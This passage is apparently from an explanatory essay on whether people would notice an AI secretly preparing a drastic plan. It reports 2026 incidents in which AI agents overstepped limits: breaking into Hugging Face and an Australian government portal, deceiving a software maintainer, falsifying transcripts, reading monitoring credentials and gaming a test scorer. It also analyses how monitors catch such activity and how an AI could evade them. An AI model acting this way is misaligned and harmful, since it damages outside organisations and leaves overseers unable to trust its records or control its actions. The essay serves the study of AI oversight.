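### What each kind of preparation leaves behind

| Support | Traces if an AI does it | Who could see them |
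|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Computing use, written reasoning | The company running the AI |
| Rehearsal in software | The same, plus records on any outside system it touches | That company and the system's owner |
| Rehearsal with people | Messages and conversations | Everyone it contacts |
| Test articles | Orders, payments, deliveries, rented space, hired hands, sometimes noise | Suppliers, banks, workers, neighbours |
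| Redundancy | More computing for extra copies, or a second set of purchases for physical backups | The same observers, with a second chance to notice |

Modelling leaves the smallest trace, because an AI company's machines run calculations all day. At OpenAI, a typical researcher's coding agents use thousands of dollars' worth of computing a day, so a few hundred dollars spent on an unrelated simulation would hardly stand out. Once the AI accesses another organisation's system, that organisation has a record too.

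Test articles leave the largest traces, and nobody can fully control where those traces go. Fallout from the Trinity test reached a paper mill more than a thousand miles away. But each supplier or worker sees only a small piece of the project, as the builders at the Trinity site did, so a physical trace can be easy to observe but hard to understand.

For an AI that wanted to stay hidden, backups and realistic tests would therefore raise the chance of success but also the chance of discovery, since a second laboratory means a second set of orders and workers. Relying on calculation would be safest for secrecy, but calculation can't account for facts that nobody has measured.

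### Fewer people, more records

Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the Manhattan Project, and some of them revealed secrets. An AI working alone, with no staff, would have almost no chance of exposure under a model like Grimes's, which is based on the number of people who know a secret.

But a physicist at Los Alamos could think about betraying the project without leaving a record. Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that text along with every command the model runs. The text may leave out things that influenced the model, but a reader would still know far more about the model than Groves's security officers knew about Klaus Fuchs. Several incidents in 2026 tested whether anyone would read such records in time.

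### How long it took in 2026

That summer, AI agents repeatedly did things on other people's computers that nobody had asked them to do. The table shows how long people took to recognise this.

| What happened | Began | Recognised | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 9 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face |
| The same break-in, as the work of OpenAI's agents | 9 July | 20 July | OpenAI |
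| Unsanctioned acts during British government tests | 25 July | 28 July | The institute running the tests |
| Access to an Australian government portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI |
| Failed attempts on a Canadian government site | 28 May | By 28 September | An outside laboratory |

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skills for which OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last action came on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off access. The company had spotted the break-in with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but the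 company did not know whose it was. Much of the break-in took place over a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert about this break-in took longer.

OpenAI had received several warnings before then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a later incident did not recognize the significance of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, investigators found that the agents had taken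 control of it. The investigators repaired the damage, and testing resumed two days later.

So people saw the trace three times in six weeks. In May the news did not reach the right people, in June the staff who could have acted decided not to, and in July investigators understood the security problem but not how the agents were working together.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, adds that on 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led to an investigation that turned up some Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the attacker was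 its own agents. OpenAI then stopped the tests and announced its involvement on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was quicker. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The alert came about three days after the first action because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these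 tests as they ran.

The Australian case took the longest to discover of the confirmed break-ins. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a government statistics site after the site refused it some information. The agent reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review its agents' past behaviour.

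Australian government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff saw it the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. Of the 89 days between the break-in and the shutdown, about 55 passed before OpenAI recognised the problem and 5 while the agency checked. The other 29 passed between OpenAI recognising the problem and telling the agency, a delay that better detection would not have removed.

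Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists other cases. The research laboratory Transluce reported the failed Canadian attempts four months after they began, and could not say with confidence whose agents had made them. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and the police never received it. The outcome was harmless, but it shows that an AI's activity can reach an outside organisation without anyone there seeing it as a warning.

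### Reading the records

In late August 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of the Hugging Face break-in. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

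The study also shows how hard it is to read such records. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis, which produced well over a thousand pages that they could only partly check. The AI analysts made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

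Hugging Face had an easier task, because it already knew something was wrong and had only one intruder's actions to examine. It used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the first commercial models it tried refused to help, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. It switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

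Finding a problem nobody has reported is much harder. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Suppose a company checks one billion runs, a thousand of which contain something serious. Its automatic check catches 99% of those and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It would flag 990 serious runs and about a million harmless ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to review them all.

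A second check of the same quality, applied to the flagged runs, would cut the false alarms to about a thousand, and roughly half of the remaining alerts would be real. That works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two copies of one model would probably make many of the same ones. The companies still have far more cases than that. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

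Records are also useful only if they are intact. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments, and the researchers might have missed subtler cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

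Human conspirators sometimes inform on each other, but an AI's copies may be less likely to. Some of the July agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined it, and the alerts that OpenAI acted on came from security tools. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single model, so the decisions of the 1,200 agents were much less independent than those of 1,200 people would have been. The agents might have been less willing to join in something worse, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine that.

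### Opportunists and planners

As far as anyone has found, none of these incidents was a rehearsal for a larger plan. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass their test, and seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wherever Wijk and colleagues saw agents discuss falsifying records, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. AISI's agents were trying to complete a hacking exercise, and the institute can't yet say to what extent they understood that they were dealing with real people. The Australian agent was trying to get statistics.

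The incidents are therefore poor evidence about how often an AI would try something drastic. They also happened under unusual conditions. When OpenAI later repeated the kind of test that had led to the break-in, but added the instructions and software used in its public product, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

The incidents in the table are better evidence about observers, though it is hard to say whether they suggest that an AI's preparations would be noticed. An improvising agent has little reason to hide from people, so a careful planner should be harder to catch. On the other hand, companies did not expect this behaviour in June, and they do now. The table also includes only incidents that someone found, so nobody can work out from it how many remain undiscovered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported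 in October that OpenAI had rated two newly disclosed cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

### Noticed, and noticed in time

The argument that people would notice starts from what an AI lacks. An untried and drastic plan will probably need measurements that nobody has taken, and taking them leaves traces with suppliers, workers or the owners of other computers. These observers can catch what the AI's own company misses, as Hugging Face did. Suppose that each of the four steps from observation to action succeeds 80% of the time. A single trace then leads to action with probability

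$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

but if there are five traces, each with its own independent observers, the chance that at least one leads to action is

$$1-(1-0.41)^5 \approx 0.93$$

Stopping an AI that runs on somebody else's computers can also be quick, as AISI showed by ending the run. Talking an AI out of an attack may not work. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic, reviewing the AISI incident, found it very hard to divert its model, even after telling the model it was dealing with real people.

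The weakest premise here is that the observers are independent. If every trace looks like ordinary work, everyone who sees one may misread it for the same reason, and five traces then give little more chance of detection than one. OpenAI's staff had three good chances to notice before the break-in, and nobody connected them. People who now expect such attacks should do better, though they will also raise more false alarms, as American and British intelligence did over Iraq in 2002.

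The opposing argument is that an AI could prepare inside its permitted work, where there is too much to read and the readers are mostly other AIs. It could also act faster than people respond. Willison notes that the agents at Hugging Face went from controlling part of one machine to administering several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A years-long project like the Manhattan Project would outlast even the four months that passed in the Canadian case, but a plan carried out over a weekend might be finished before anyone read the alert. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the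 last one we get".

This argument depends on the AI finding everything it needs within its permitted work and never making a conspicuous mistake. Staying hidden would itself be an untried operation, and the AI could not easily rehearse it, because it would have to guess what its observers check. The July agents guessed wrong about the scorer, the observer they cared about most. They had the answers to their test within hours, but they had read that the scorer would check how they got those answers, so hundreds of them worked for days to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.
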